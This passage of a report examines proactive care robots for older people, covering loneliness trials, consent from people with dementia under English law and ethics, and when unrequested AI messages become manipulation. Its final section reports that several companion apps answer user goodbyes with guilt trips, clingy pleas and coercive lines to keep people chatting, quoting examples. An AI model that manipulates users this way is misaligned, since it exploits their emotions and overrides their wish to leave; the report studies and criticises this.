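The trial tested a package of robot, human operators, scheduled greetings and reminders, while the control group had no equivalent of a sympathetic person available day and night. The trial therefore can't show how much any one part of the package contributed, including speaking first. Murayama and Takase expect the findings to apply to fully automated robots too, because users of both kinds describe similar experiences. That seems optimistic, since participants told them that replies written by people made the conversations feel authentic.

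### Quiet robots, phone calls and missing results

Robots that can't hold a conversation have also reduced loneliness. Murayama and Takase describe three earlier randomised trials in care facilities. Loneliness fell in the trials of AIBO, a robot dog, and Paro, a robot seal, but did not change significantly in the trial of Pepper, the talking humanoid that Gangaraju and colleagues later programmed to help people find their medicine. The trials differed in too many ways to show that Paro reduces loneliness more than Pepper does. But if a robot seal can make people less lonely, some of the benefit that ElliQ's users report may come simply from having the robot there.

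The same difficulty applies to Hyodol, a soft talking doll that South Korean local governments have given to older people living alone. It greets people and reminds them to take their medicine, but they can also hug it. Comparing people's mood before and after they receive the doll can't separate the effect of the greetings and reminders from the effect of hugging it.

Automated check-in calls, such as those from CareCall, a service run by the Korean company Naver, don't involve a physical robot. Irfan and colleagues summarise a study in which a language-model chatbot phoned socially isolated middle-aged adults. People felt that its questions about their health and hobbies gave them emotional support and eased their loneliness, but they found it impersonal because it didn't follow up on what they had told it in earlier calls. A person can reasonably expect a caller who asked about their bad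 knee last week to remember it, and asking again as if for the first time may make the call feel like a routine check. These are users' impressions, and everyone in such a service receives calls, so these impressions don't show what the calls add.

Some relevant trials have no available results. Baycrest's *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness*, a registry entry from a Canadian centre for older people, describes a randomised trial in which one group would have ElliQ for eight weeks while another waited for it. The researchers planned to recruit 100 people but enrolled 54. The trial is listed as completed, but the entry contains no findings. *Humanoid robot intervention vs. treatment as usual for loneliness* (Lavin, Lesage and colleagues, 2022) set out a plan to test a lifelike robot called Grace with 74 residents of Canadian care homes. The registry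 now lists that trial as withdrawn (Lady Davis Institute's *Humanoid Robot vs Treatment as Usual for Loneliness*). Neither trial would have isolated the effect of a robot starting the conversation, since both compared having a robot with not having one. But if disappointing results are less likely to be published, the published studies will make care robots look better than they are.

Research from 2026 has explored what people want more than it has measured what helps them. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (Zhang and Qin, 2026) maps 32 studies of AI and related technology for older people, with very different methods and outcomes. It does not rate the studies' quality or estimate an overall effect. *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people* (Satake, 2026) examines whether people in Britain and Japan found a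 robot that used a language model acceptable, but not whether it reduced loneliness.

Tang, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) studied older people's use of an Amazon Echo Dot, a smart speaker, and concluded that future devices should make more small talk and start more conversations. This recommendation is plausible, given that the device mostly waits for commands, but the study didn't test it, because no participant lived with a speaker that kept starting conversations.

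### Why a reminder can feel like an order

Reminders are among the easiest forms of initiative to program, and carers often want them, but older people are less keen. Łukasik, Tobis and colleagues (2018), in *Could Robots Help Older People with Age-Related Nutritional Problems?*, showed a photograph of a home-care robot to 252 people in five European countries and asked what it should do. Of those under 65, 89.2% agreed that it should remind an older person to eat or drink, compared with 67.5% of those aged 65 or over.

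The two age groups differed much less on other functions. About 78% of the older group and 83% of the younger group wanted the robot to give advice on healthy eating, and 70% and 73% wanted it to monitor how much the person ate and drank. So a dislike of robots or of being watched among older people doesn't fully explain the larger difference.

Łukasik and colleagues explain the gap with politeness theory, which holds that people try to protect their "face", the image they present to others. Part of that image is that they make their own decisions. An offer of help can threaten it by implying that the person can't cope. A reminder can go further and sound like an order about what to do and when. Someone who accepts a reminder to drink also has to accept that they can no longer be relied on to do something so basic.

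Another explanation is that the two groups were imagining different situations. Łukasik and colleagues note that older respondents tended to picture the robot in their own homes, while younger ones pictured it with somebody else. The older respondents also lived independently, so many may have said no because they didn't need reminding. But need doesn't seem to be the only factor. In earlier research that Łukasik and colleagues cite, older people with cognitive impairment thought robots didn't need to give such reminders, while carers and medical staff thought they should.

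Carers may therefore underestimate how much interruptions bother the person they care for. A daughter may think a reminder to drink wastes only a few seconds, but by the tenth one that week her mother may find it insulting, even if she had forgotten.

The subject of the reminder probably matters too. Irfan and colleagues held workshops with 28 people aged 65 or over in Sweden, who wanted a companion robot to tell them about the day's appointments. Anyone can forget an appointment, so being reminded of one implies little about the listener's abilities. Being told to drink water is more personal. Asking "Shall we have some tea?" might get the same result with less offence, though a robot would need different wording because it can't drink tea.

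Robots can also offend people when they start a conversation for reasons other than giving a reminder. Irfan and colleagues cite other studies in which people found proactive robots too talkative, rude, intrusive or patronising, or felt that the robots threatened their independence.

### People who like being spoken to first

Other users value being approached for its own sake. In a company survey published by Intuition Robotics (2022), ElliQ's users ranked the behaviours that most gave them a sense of companionship. Asking about them or their well-being came first, greeting them or saying goodnight second, offering activities fifth, and listening when they needed to talk sixth. ElliQ can do the top two without being asked and without having anything useful to say.

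Someone who hasn't heard a voice since yesterday may value a robot's "Good morning, how did you sleep?" because the robot noticed they were up. An 84-year-old man in the Japanese trial said greetings at set times gave his days a good rhythm, and a 72-year-old man liked the reminders even though he already knew his schedule.

Fortune (2023) interviewed a New York widow who had lost her husband of 65 years and wondered whether she could have got through the months afterwards without ElliQ. With the robot there, she said, "I have somebody to talk to". When she fell in her television room, ElliQ heard her call out and rang her neighbour and then her daughter. This was probably the most valuable thing the robot did for her, but she had called for help, so a robot that only responded to requests could have done it too. She may also have become emotionally dependent on ElliQ, which a loneliness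 score doesn't measure.

The older people in the Swedish workshops wanted a robot to start conversations when they were alone and to listen quietly when they had company. For example, it could stay silent during a card game with friends and talk about the game afterwards. That would avoid many badly timed remarks, but it would also mean recording friends who may not have agreed to it. The participants were imagining a robot they had watched for two minutes, so their preferences might change after living with one.

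### The same robot, with initiative switched on or off

To find out whether speaking first helps, researchers would have to give everyone the same robot, with the same voice, games and reminders available on request, and vary only whether it starts conversations. If people whose robots started conversations became less lonely than the others, the robot's presence couldn't explain the difference.

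The result would be more useful with a third version that spoke first at fixed times, as BOCCO emo did. Comparing it with the silent version would show whether people benefit from being spoken to, and comparing it with the version that chose its own moments would show whether sensing and inference improve on a timetable. If they don't, a lonely person could get the same benefit without a camera in the living room.

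*Addressing loneliness and isolation in older adults* (Ring, Barry and colleagues, 2013) compared an animated conversational agent that started conversations with one that waited for the person to begin. The agent spent a week in the homes of 14 older adults, and a motion sensor triggered its approaches. It did more for loneliness when it started the conversation. This is the most direct evidence that speaking first can help a lonely person, but in such a small group, one or two people having an unusually good or bad week could change the result. The trigger was also crude, so the pilot supports greeting people who walk past more than it supports acting on elaborate guesses about their feelings.

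Experiments outside care show that a robot that takes the initiative can increase interaction without improving the outcome. In *When May I Help You?* (2026), pairs of people worked with a humanoid robot to solve puzzles in an escape room. One version of the robot answered only when they addressed it. The other listened continuously, offered help and occasionally restarted the conversation. People interacted much more with the proactive version, but the overall success rate was 71% with it and 93% with the version that waited. The researchers present this gap as descriptive, so it may be due to chance. Still, it is a reason not to treat frequent interaction as proof that a robot is helping.

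*Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with three versions of a robot helper. One waited for the person to decide when it should act, one stepped in when it detected that they needed help, and one helped whenever it could. People collaborated best with the third, but most said they would rather control the timing themselves. In a care home or a flat, where the aim is for someone to feel better rather than to finish a task, that preference should probably carry more weight than in a factory.

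A proper trial of initiative in care would need to be much larger than the existing ones. If half of the 3.1-point effect in Japan came from the robot speaking first, a trial would need about 200 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that half, given how much participants' scores varied. That is roughly six times as many as completed the Japanese trial.

Broadbent told Demaitre that was a lot of robots for a university to buy, but it isn't a lot for a company that already has them in people's homes. Intuition Robotics updates ElliQ's software every three to four weeks, and New York planned to hand out 834 of the robots. The company could have made ElliQ start conversations less often for half of the users who agreed to take part, left every other feature alone, and compared the two groups' loneliness two months later.

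## Can a person with dementia consent to being approached by an AI system?

Researchers who tested BOCCO emo in Japan recruited only people without cognitive impairment, who could decide for themselves whether to accept a robot. Many of the people who might gain most from a robot that speaks first can't make that decision as easily. Someone with dementia may agree to a robot, later forget about it, and be frightened when it speaks.

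Informed consent is permission from someone who understands what they are agreeing to and is free to refuse. Dementia erodes understanding gradually and unevenly, so a person who can no longer follow a privacy policy may still know whether she wants an AI system to talk to her at breakfast.

### Why one signature is not enough

Suppose the woman in the kitchen signed a form on the morning her robot arrived, soon after she was diagnosed with early dementia. A technician went through the features, and she agreed that the robot could greet her, remind her about her tablets and watch the kitchen at night.

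The law of England and Wales gives that form less weight than the technician might expect. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* treats capacity as the ability to make a particular decision ("in relation to a matter") at a particular moment ("at the material time"). The person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice. Retaining it for a short time can be enough, so the woman may make a valid decision about the robot today even if she forgets it by tomorrow.

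A single signature covers features of the robot that call for different decisions. She only needs to know what a greeting from the robot is like to decide whether she wants a "good morning". But to decide whether a company may keep a year's record of her nights and train software on it, she has to imagine uses of the data that the technician may not know about either.

Her capacity also varies through the day. Akinrintoyo and Salomons interviewed carers who described confusion that came and went within hours and was often worst at night. The technician asked for her agreement at ten in the morning, but the robot may approach her at three the next morning, when she might not understand what it is.

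Her capacity is likely to decline while the system keeps learning. The robot knows nothing about her habits at first, but two years later it may know when she sleeps, which tone of voice gets her to take a tablet and roughly how advanced her dementia is. It probably also approaches her more often, because she needs more help. She agreed to a simple device that she understood well, but now lives with a more capable one that she understands less. Tamir (2025), in *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots*, therefore argues that carers should reassess capacity over time and ask for the person's own consent whenever they regain the ability to give it.

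### Helping someone decide, and deciding for them

Three principles at the start of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* apply when a robot approaches a person with dementia. Others must assume that she has capacity until someone establishes that she lacks it. They can't treat her as unable to decide until they have taken all practicable steps to help her. An unwise decision is not enough to show that she lacks capacity, so they can't conclude that she lacks it just because she doesn't want a robot talking to her.

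Supported decision-making means giving someone the help they need to make their own decision. For the woman, it could mean asking in the morning, with a friend present, and showing her the robot giving a reminder instead of describing one. Her friend could then ask her what the robot will do if she gets up at night, because a correct answer in her own words is better evidence of understanding than a signature. Adekoya, Daum and colleagues (2025), in *Implications of Public Disclosure of Personal Information in a Mobile Alert App*, used this "teach-back" method before interviewing people with dementia about an app for finding missing people. They asked an open question about the information letter to check that each person understood the procedure, the risks and how to withdraw.

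Tamir discusses a sliding scale, on which riskier interventions require more capacity to consent. Tamir also points out that a robot built to seem human misleads people about what it is, and that someone may need more capacity to see through this, even when the robot is only for companionship or monitoring, which might seem to require little. If so, making a robot more lifelike reduces the number of people who can properly consent to it.

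When the woman can't make a decision even with help, someone else has to make it for her, which is called proxy consent. To have a general power to consent, her daughter needs a lasting power of attorney, which her mother must grant while she still has capacity, or an appointment by a court. Being her daughter isn't enough. Carers without either can still make everyday decisions about care, but anyone who decides for her must act in her best interests, taking account of her past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. They must also consider whether something less restrictive would do, such as a motion sensor in the kitchen instead of a camera.

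Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities challenges this arrangement more deeply. It recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention concluded that states should replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making. If nobody can establish what a person wants after serious efforts, the committee said, others should act on the best interpretation of her "will and preferences" rather than on their view of her best interests.

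Critics reply that interpreting the will of someone who can't express it is still a proxy decision. That seems right, but the committee's approach changes the question the proxy has to answer. A daughter may well approve ten reminders a day to drink water if she asks what is good for her mother, but she may approve none if she asks what her mother would want and remembers that her mother has always disliked being fussed over.

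### Assent, dissent and a Supreme Court ruling

A person who can't give formal consent can still show agreement (assent) or refusal (dissent). They might assent by smiling, answering or holding out a hand to the robot, or dissent by turning away, pushing the robot or putting a tea towel over its camera.

In *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), the UK Supreme Court gave such signs more weight in a different setting. The case concerned people who lack the legal capacity to decide where they live and who live under close supervision. The court held that such a person may still give or withhold "valid consent" to confinement by expressing wishes and feelings. She needs only enough awareness of her situation to know and communicate whether she is happy with it. If there is serious doubt about her feelings, nobody should infer that she consents.

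The case concerned confinement, so it sets no rule for robots, but the judges' reasoning is relevant to them. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026) quotes the judges acknowledging that it can be hard to tell whether an impaired person is agreeing or objecting. The judges also listed electronic monitoring among the measures that carers can overuse or misuse, even in someone's own home.

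Giving weight to assent can also remove protection. If a person's apparent contentment counts as valid consent, her confinement no longer counts as a deprivation of liberty, and she loses safeguards such as the right to have a court review it. Disability charities reacted with alarm to the UK Supreme Court's judgment, according to the International Bar Association's *UK Supreme Court judgment prompts alarm and concern for vulnerable people* (2026). Judges are still working out what protection remains. In October, a judge considered what the right to private life requires for twin sisters who were not deprived of their liberty, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026).

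If the woman shows that she wants the robot to stop talking, it should normally stop. A smile is a good reason to continue the conversation, but her family and the company still have a duty to check whether the camera, the records and the reminders remain right for her.

### How dementia studies obtained agreement

*Positive Emotional Responses to Socially Assistive Robots in People With Dementia* (Otaka, Osawa and colleagues, 2024) used dementia severity to determine who gave consent. The researchers showed three small robots to 29 residents of Japanese nursing homes. Residents who scored 0 or 1 on the Clinical Dementia Rating, where 3 is severe dementia, gave their own informed consent. For those who scored 2 or 3, a family member consented, and the researchers then explained the procedure to the resident in plain language and asked for their approval.

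This approach is easy to apply, and it keeps the resident involved after the family has signed. But it relies on a general rating of dementia instead of judging whether the resident can make the particular decision. A resident with moderate dementia may be able to decide whether to hold a robot cat for 30 seconds. Someone with mild dementia may not understand what software will do with a video of her face.

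Another method is to keep checking for agreement during each session. Grogan, Harriman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, consistency and transparency*, did this in an Australian interview study about respite care that did not involve AI. They gave people with dementia easy-read forms in advance, let them bring a supporter and watched for non-verbal signs of unwillingness throughout. If they saw any, they planned to stop the interview, then resume after a break, reschedule or not continue. They never had to stop an interview, but only four people with dementia took part and all could make an informed decision, so the study provides little evidence of how well the method detects a wish to stop.

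When recruiting for the study, staff at the care provider invited only the clients they personally thought suitable, whether or not others met the criteria. More people took part when the researchers contacted them directly at the last site. A well-meaning relative asked for proxy consent may likewise decide that "Mum wouldn't cope with a robot" and refuse before anyone has asked her.

For people with more advanced dementia, even a simple question can be a burden. In *Distributed agency in HRI*, Graf, Zarp-Falden and colleagues (2024) tested a plant-watering robot with 15 residents of a dementia care home. The residents' legal guardians consented. Staff told the residents about the study but could not be sure that they understood. The researchers steered the robot by remote control and let residents begin any close contact. Their ethics committee thought that asking people with dementia for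 an explicit yes or no would cause them stress, so on its advice the researchers counted a positive or neutral response as consent and a negative one as withdrawal.

Counting a neutral response as consent is reasonable when a robot is only passing a resident on its way to a pot plant, but it would be a poor rule for a robot that starts conversations. A resident who stares ahead while a robot talks to her may be content, frightened, or unsure how to make it stop. Active responses can be ambiguous too. Some residents grabbed the ship roughly and tried to tip it over, which might have been a protest or an attempt to see what was underneath.

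Research on wearable devices shows how easily designers can treat refusal as a technical fault. *Enhancing Enrollment and Adherence in Long-Term Wearable Research on Dementia* (Peterson, St Louis and Flannagan, 2025) reviewed 58 studies, of which 14 raised the capacity to consent and 7 discussed people taking the device off. In some studies, carers or researchers liked devices they could conceal, partly because the wearer would be less likely to resist or remove them. Hiding a sensor produces more complete data, but someone who keeps pulling off a wristband may be refusing in the only way she still can, and hiding the sensor would prevent her from doing so.

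### Where people with and without memory problems draw the line

In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025) asked older people and carers how much an AI agent should be allowed to do. They interviewed 34 people in the United States, mostly from senior centres in low-income areas. Sixteen were older adults who considered themselves healthy, and the other 18 were nine pairs of a person with memory problems and the relative who cared for them.

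The researchers used a method called speed dating, in which participants react to a quick series of imagined futures. In one storyboard, a woman assures her son that stopping at a green light was a one-off, and the agent mentions two more driving mistakes from the same week. In another, a man with a history of wandering walks towards his front door, and the agent locks it and messages his wife. Others covered money, cooking, friendships and washing. Healthy participants saw healthy characters in the same situations, because healthy people in pilot sessions hadn't identified with characters who had memory problems.

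The healthy group mostly wanted an agent that stayed in the background and followed instructions. One 71-year-old man said it "can only do what you tell 'em". Several didn't want it involved in their finances. Many worried that accepting an agent's help would make them more likely to develop dementia, yet they expected an agent helping them later to already know them intimately.

People with memory problems would let the agent go further. They wanted it to point out mistakes they might miss, and a 69-year-old man said his children would need to know if he made such mistakes often. Some hoped it could speak for them when they no longer could. A 70-year-old woman wanted to write the agent into her legal paperwork while she still had her faculties, so that it could help ensure her wishes were carried out. But one woman feared that her children would question the agent about her driving and that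 it would "rat you out".

Carers generally wanted to control the agent and have the final say, because they felt responsible for what happened, though one husband thought a good enough agent should take part in decisions. Carers also wanted to choose who else learned about the person's decline, and they dreaded a constant stream of alerts.

The groups were less distinct than this suggests. Seven of the 16 "healthy" participants reported memory problems in the questionnaire, and only one of the nine people in the other group had a recorded diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment. Those nine also answered with their carers beside them, which probably made it harder to ask for privacy from them. All the participants were reacting to drawings, and all were well enough to consent to the study, so the wish for a more assertive agent comes from people imagining a later stage of their own illness.

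Chang and colleagues suggest that people could adopt an agent while healthy, give it time to learn about them in the background, and have it take a more active role when they need it. But this would use the original consent for much more than the person agreed to. Someone who accepted a tool for arranging lifts would end up with an agent that speaks for her to her family.

In the pilot sessions, people with memory problems tended to react badly to the words "AI" and "agents" but were more open to the same scenarios when the researchers said "bot". The researchers changed the wording, which is sensible in an interview about needs. If a company did the same on a consent form, more people would sign it without understanding the product any better.

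### She agreed before and refuses now

The woman asked for reminders two years ago, but when the robot gives her one today, she tells it to go away. Adekoya and colleagues interviewed a service provider who described the same conflict between "the real self before dementia" and "what the person wants in the moment".

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that the wishes a person had before dementia should still be respected. He distinguished experiential interests, such as comfort and enjoyment, from critical interests, which are the things that make a life good by the person's own standards, such as raising children well or staying independent. He thought autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives around their own values. Someone with advanced dementia can no longer do this, so respecting her autonomy means respecting the choices she made when she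 could. Dworkin called this precedent autonomy.

Dworkin tested the idea on Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as strikingly happy. He imagined that years earlier she had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness. He accepted that there might be good reasons to treat her anyway, but thought it would violate her autonomy, however much she now enjoyed her days.

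Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, objected in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that people who sign such documents know little about what living with dementia will be like for them. If they stay well, they can change their minds as they learn more, but dementia takes that chance away, so the document may bind them to a mistake. Many people also take life a day at a time and don't want it to form a coherent whole. The illness may even change someone so much that it is unclear why the earlier person should have authority over the later one. Dresser would base decisions on the person's present interests.

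A defender of Dworkin can answer that people also marry and choose careers without knowing how things will turn out, and that if present comfort always takes priority, nobody can make sure that their values will count at the end of their life. In 1999 the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska questioned Dworkin's view of how much dementia takes away, arguing that many people in the earlier and middle stages still care about things for reasons they would stand by, even if they need help to act on them. If so, the woman's "go away" may express a conviction that she should manage her own day, rather than a passing irritation.

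The two sides mostly agree that the robot should stop giving a low-stakes prompt if it annoys her. Suppose the robot reminds her to have a cup of tea at four, as she once asked. Few people's idea of a good life depends on tea reminders, so Dworkin's argument gives little reason to continue them, and it may even count against them if she has always hated fuss. On Dresser's view, her annoyance is real and one missed cup does little harm.

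Now suppose the reminder is for a tablet that helps prevent strokes. Dworkin's argument has more force if she asked for the reminder because she had watched her brother live with the effects of a stroke and was determined to avoid the same. But Dresser's argument also supports trying again, because a person's present interests are not the same as her present wishes, and she is the one who would suffer the stroke. On either view, the robot could come back in half an hour and word the reminder differently, since she may have been refusing the voice or the timing rather than the tablet.

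Dworkin's and Dresser's arguments lead to different conclusions when a person's earlier conviction conflicts with a present pleasure. If a lifelong vegetarian with dementia once asked a robot to remind her should she ever forget she was vegetarian, and she now happily eats sausage rolls, Dworkin's argument supports the reminder, while Dresser's supports letting her eat without it.

Dresser's argument is the stronger one when a robot makes the approach. The woman can't connect the voice with a choice she no longer remembers, so she experiences it as a machine telling her off in her own kitchen. Sending it away may also be one of the few things she still controls. Her earlier agreement can justify a first attempt, and a second when her health is at serious risk, but it does little to justify persisting until she gives in.

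### A consent procedure for a robot that speaks first

A household could turn these arguments into settings for each type of approach, which the woman chooses while she can, with help if she needs it. They might look like this:

| Approach | What she decides in advance | If she doesn't respond | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting or small talk | Whether she wants it, and at what hours | Stop | Stop for the day |
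| Everyday reminder, such as tea | Which reminders she wants | Stop | Stop, and suspend that reminder if she keeps refusing |
| Important reminder, such as a tablet to prevent strokes | How many attempts, and which person takes over | Try again later in different words | Try once more later, then leave it to a person |
| Warning of immediate danger, such as a lit stove | Whether it may speak when she has asked for quiet | Repeat the warning | Repeat it once, then get the help she agreed to |

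The table's rule for silence varies by row because misreading silence can do more harm in some situations than in others. If the robot takes a blank look as a refusal, she might miss a remark about the weather, but missing a warning about the stove could lead to a fire. Involving another person raises its own privacy questions, so she should decide about that separately.

The robot also needs to check her advance choices afresh each time it approaches. A formal request for consent wouldn't work, because if the robot started conversations as often as ElliQ did in 2020, she would face about 1,300 requests a year. The robot could instead say her name and wait. It can go on if she turns towards it or answers, and leave the tea for another day if she looks away.

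Recognising a refusal is the weakest part technically. COACH couldn't tell a refusal from a memory lapse, and although software can now transcribe what someone says, a turned shoulder is harder to interpret. In the studies by Grogan and colleagues and by Graf and colleagues, people watched for refusals. Otaka and colleagues used software to read residents' faces, but it measured emotions such as happiness and fear, not refusal. Although the residents were sitting in front of a camera in a quiet place, the software could analyse only 81% of the video frames and failed altogether with one of the 29 residents, and a dark kitchen would be harder. A robot should therefore also offer ways to refuse that need no interpretation, such as a large button that silences it, and it should treat a cloth over the camera as an instruction to stop.

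Finally, somebody should review the settings at fixed intervals, perhaps every three months, and also after a hospital stay, a new software feature or a sudden rise in refusals. They should ask the woman again, at a time of day when she is usually clear, and look at what she has been refusing. More refusals might mean that her dementia has progressed, that she is depressed, or that the robot annoys her. Permission for small talk and everyday reminders could lapse unless someone renews it, so that the robot doesn't keep chatting for years without anyone asking whether she still likes it.

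Researchers have used several parts of this procedure with people who have dementia, including teach-back, a relative's consent combined with the person's own approval, and watching for unwillingness throughout a session. This shows that those parts are practicable, but none of the studies compared its method with another or measured how many people's wish to stop went unnoticed. They also relied on trained staff during short visits, whereas a robot at home would have to detect refusals by itself, at night, for years. None of the studies tested the proposed settings for each type of approach, the robot's pause after saying her name, or the lapsing permissions.

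## When does an unrequested message become manipulation?

Someone can agree to let a system start conversations and still be manipulated by how it gets them to respond. A woman who agrees that a robot may talk to her in the evening, for example, hasn't agreed that it may make her feel guilty for going to bed.

### Persuasion, reminders, nudges and manipulation

Suppose a robot is trying to get the woman to take the tablet that helps prevent strokes. It can remind her of a goal she already has by saying that it is eight o'clock, the time she chose. It can persuade her by giving a reason, such as her doctor's estimate of how much the tablet lowers her risk. It can nudge her, which means steering her without a new reason or a penalty, perhaps by mentioning the tablet while she is holding a glass of water. Refusing to turn on the television until she swallows the tablet would be coercion. Most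 people would call it manipulation if the robot said, "I'll be so upset if you don't take it."

Philosophers don't agree on what makes manipulation different from other forms of influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, describes proposals that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer an influential version of the bypassing view. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily notice. This definition covers a system that secretly times its messages for when someone is weakest, but not guilt trips or nagging, which people usually notice at once.

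On the trickery view, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or too much attention to something that hardly matters. The robot's "I'll be so upset" is trickery if it makes her feel guilty towards a machine that won't be upset. A teenager who nags a parent for a phone isn't tricking anybody. The pressure view still counts this as manipulation, because the nagging makes it unpleasant to keep saying no, though not so unpleasant that the parent has no real choice.

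Several philosophers therefore count influence as manipulation if it involves either trickery or pressure, and this is the most useful definition for judging messages from AI systems. A message is manipulative if it works by giving the person a false belief, an unfitting emotion or a distorted focus, or by making refusal uncomfortable for reasons unrelated to whether she should agree. The encyclopedia criticizes such definitions for not explaining what trickery and pressure have in common, but for sorting messages it matters more that the definition covers both.

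Philosophers disagree about whether nudges are manipulative. One example is a surgeon who describes an operation as having a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% death rate, which makes patients more likely to choose it. The robot's glass of water seems harmless because it would have the same effect if the robot explained it.

Many definitions of manipulation also require intent, which is hard to apply to software. A language model may guilt-trip a user because similar lines appear in its training data, or because such lines got replies, even if no one at the company wanted it to. The recipient feels the same guilt whether or not anyone intended it, so it makes sense to judge the message by how it influences the recipient and to consider intent when deciding whom to blame.

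### What changes when the system speaks first

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice chooses the moment and the subject, and is probably already thinking about that subject. When the system starts the conversation, it chooses both, and it may have information about the person's state that they haven't mentioned.

Timing matters because people find it harder to refuse at some times than at others. The encyclopedia cites the philosopher Michael Cholbi's suggestion that manipulators can exploit a person's worn-down resistance to get her to form an intention that doesn't reflect her considered values. A salesman would have to guess when her resistance is low, but a robot could predict this from a year of records showing that she sleeps badly on Sundays and agrees to most things after ten at night.

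A robot can distort a person's thinking through its choice of subject, even if everything it says is true. If it remarks to a woman that her daughter hasn't called for six days, it is correct, but it has also given her a worry she didn't have that evening.

Choosing when to send a message and what it is about can be manipulative, even though every message has to arrive at some moment and be about something. The encyclopedia's example of a man on a crowded underground train shows why. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, having to send a message at some hour doesn't justify picking the hour when the recipient is least able to say no.

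Knowing that someone is lonely doesn't in itself make a message manipulative. A good friend also rings on the evening after the funeral, choosing that time because a call would help. The friend would be glad to hear that the person already had company.

### What companion apps do when people say goodbye

The best evidence on manipulation by companion apps comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), which examines how apps reply when a user says goodbye. A goodbye withdraws the invitation to talk, so an app that tries to keep the conversation going is acting against the user's last request, even though its message isn't quite unrequested, since the user has just spoken.

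Goodbyes also give an app a clear signal to act on. Between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations from three chatbots contained a farewell, and the share could exceed half in long conversations.

The researchers then tested six popular companion apps, collecting 200 replies to farewells from each. GPT-4o wrote the user's messages for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people coded each reply. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies.

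In about a third of the manipulative replies, the chatbot suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In others, it implied that it would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. In a few, it ignored the goodbye.

To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion the researchers had built, then say goodbye. The companion answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative lines from the audit, and people could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read one of these replies in an imaginary app and rated, among other things, whether they would consider giving it up.

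| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

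Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is for the number of messages, and it is so large partly because people sent almost none after a neutral goodbye. The most effective reply added about 82 seconds to the conversation.

People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. In a further experiment with 1,160 adults, those who got the "one more thing" line were more curious than those who got a neutral goodbye (68 against 52 out of 100 after a long chat), but didn't expect to enjoy carrying on any more than they did (57 against 58). The line worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. With the other lines, some of the extra messages were from people angrily telling the chatbot off.

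Some people also kept writing out of politeness. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. Of these people, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it. One person who faced repeated pleas told the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

The backlash column is the most worrying for anyone who hopes customers will punish manipulation. People disliked the clingy and coercive replies, but the "one more thing" line, which held them longest, made them no more likely to consider quitting. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting this tactic. His own data show that readers did rate the line as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they didn't hold it against the app. A summary of the work in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) adds that curiosity is less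 likely to make people stay if they perceive manipulative intent, so noticing the tactic offers some protection.

The experiments can't show how people behave over months. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, to a chatbot they had just met, and nobody measured whether they came back the next day. The audit also doesn't show why the apps behave this way. If companies had tuned their replies to keep people chatting as long as possible, the "one more thing" type should be the most common, yet it made up only 16% of the manipulative replies. Some of the clingy replies may come from role-play characters whom users choose for their drama. Whatever the cause, Flourish's clean record shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them.

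### Messages meant to bring people back

Some companies have trained chatbots to restart a conversation that has ended. In 2025 Business Insider obtained guidelines from the data-labelling firm Alignerr for a Meta project called Omni. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* quotes their stated aim, to "provide value for users and ultimately help to improve re-engagement and user retention". In a sample message, a film-themed chatbot says it hopes the user is having "a harmonious day", asks about new favourite soundtracks and offers suggestions for the next film night.

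According to heise online's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request*, Meta confirmed the test and set limits on it. The Decoder reports that a chatbot could write first only to someone who had sent it at least five messages within 14 days. It could send one follow-up and had to stop if the person ignored it. Meta also told Business Insider that the messages should keep a positive tone and avoid sensitive topics unless the user had raised them.

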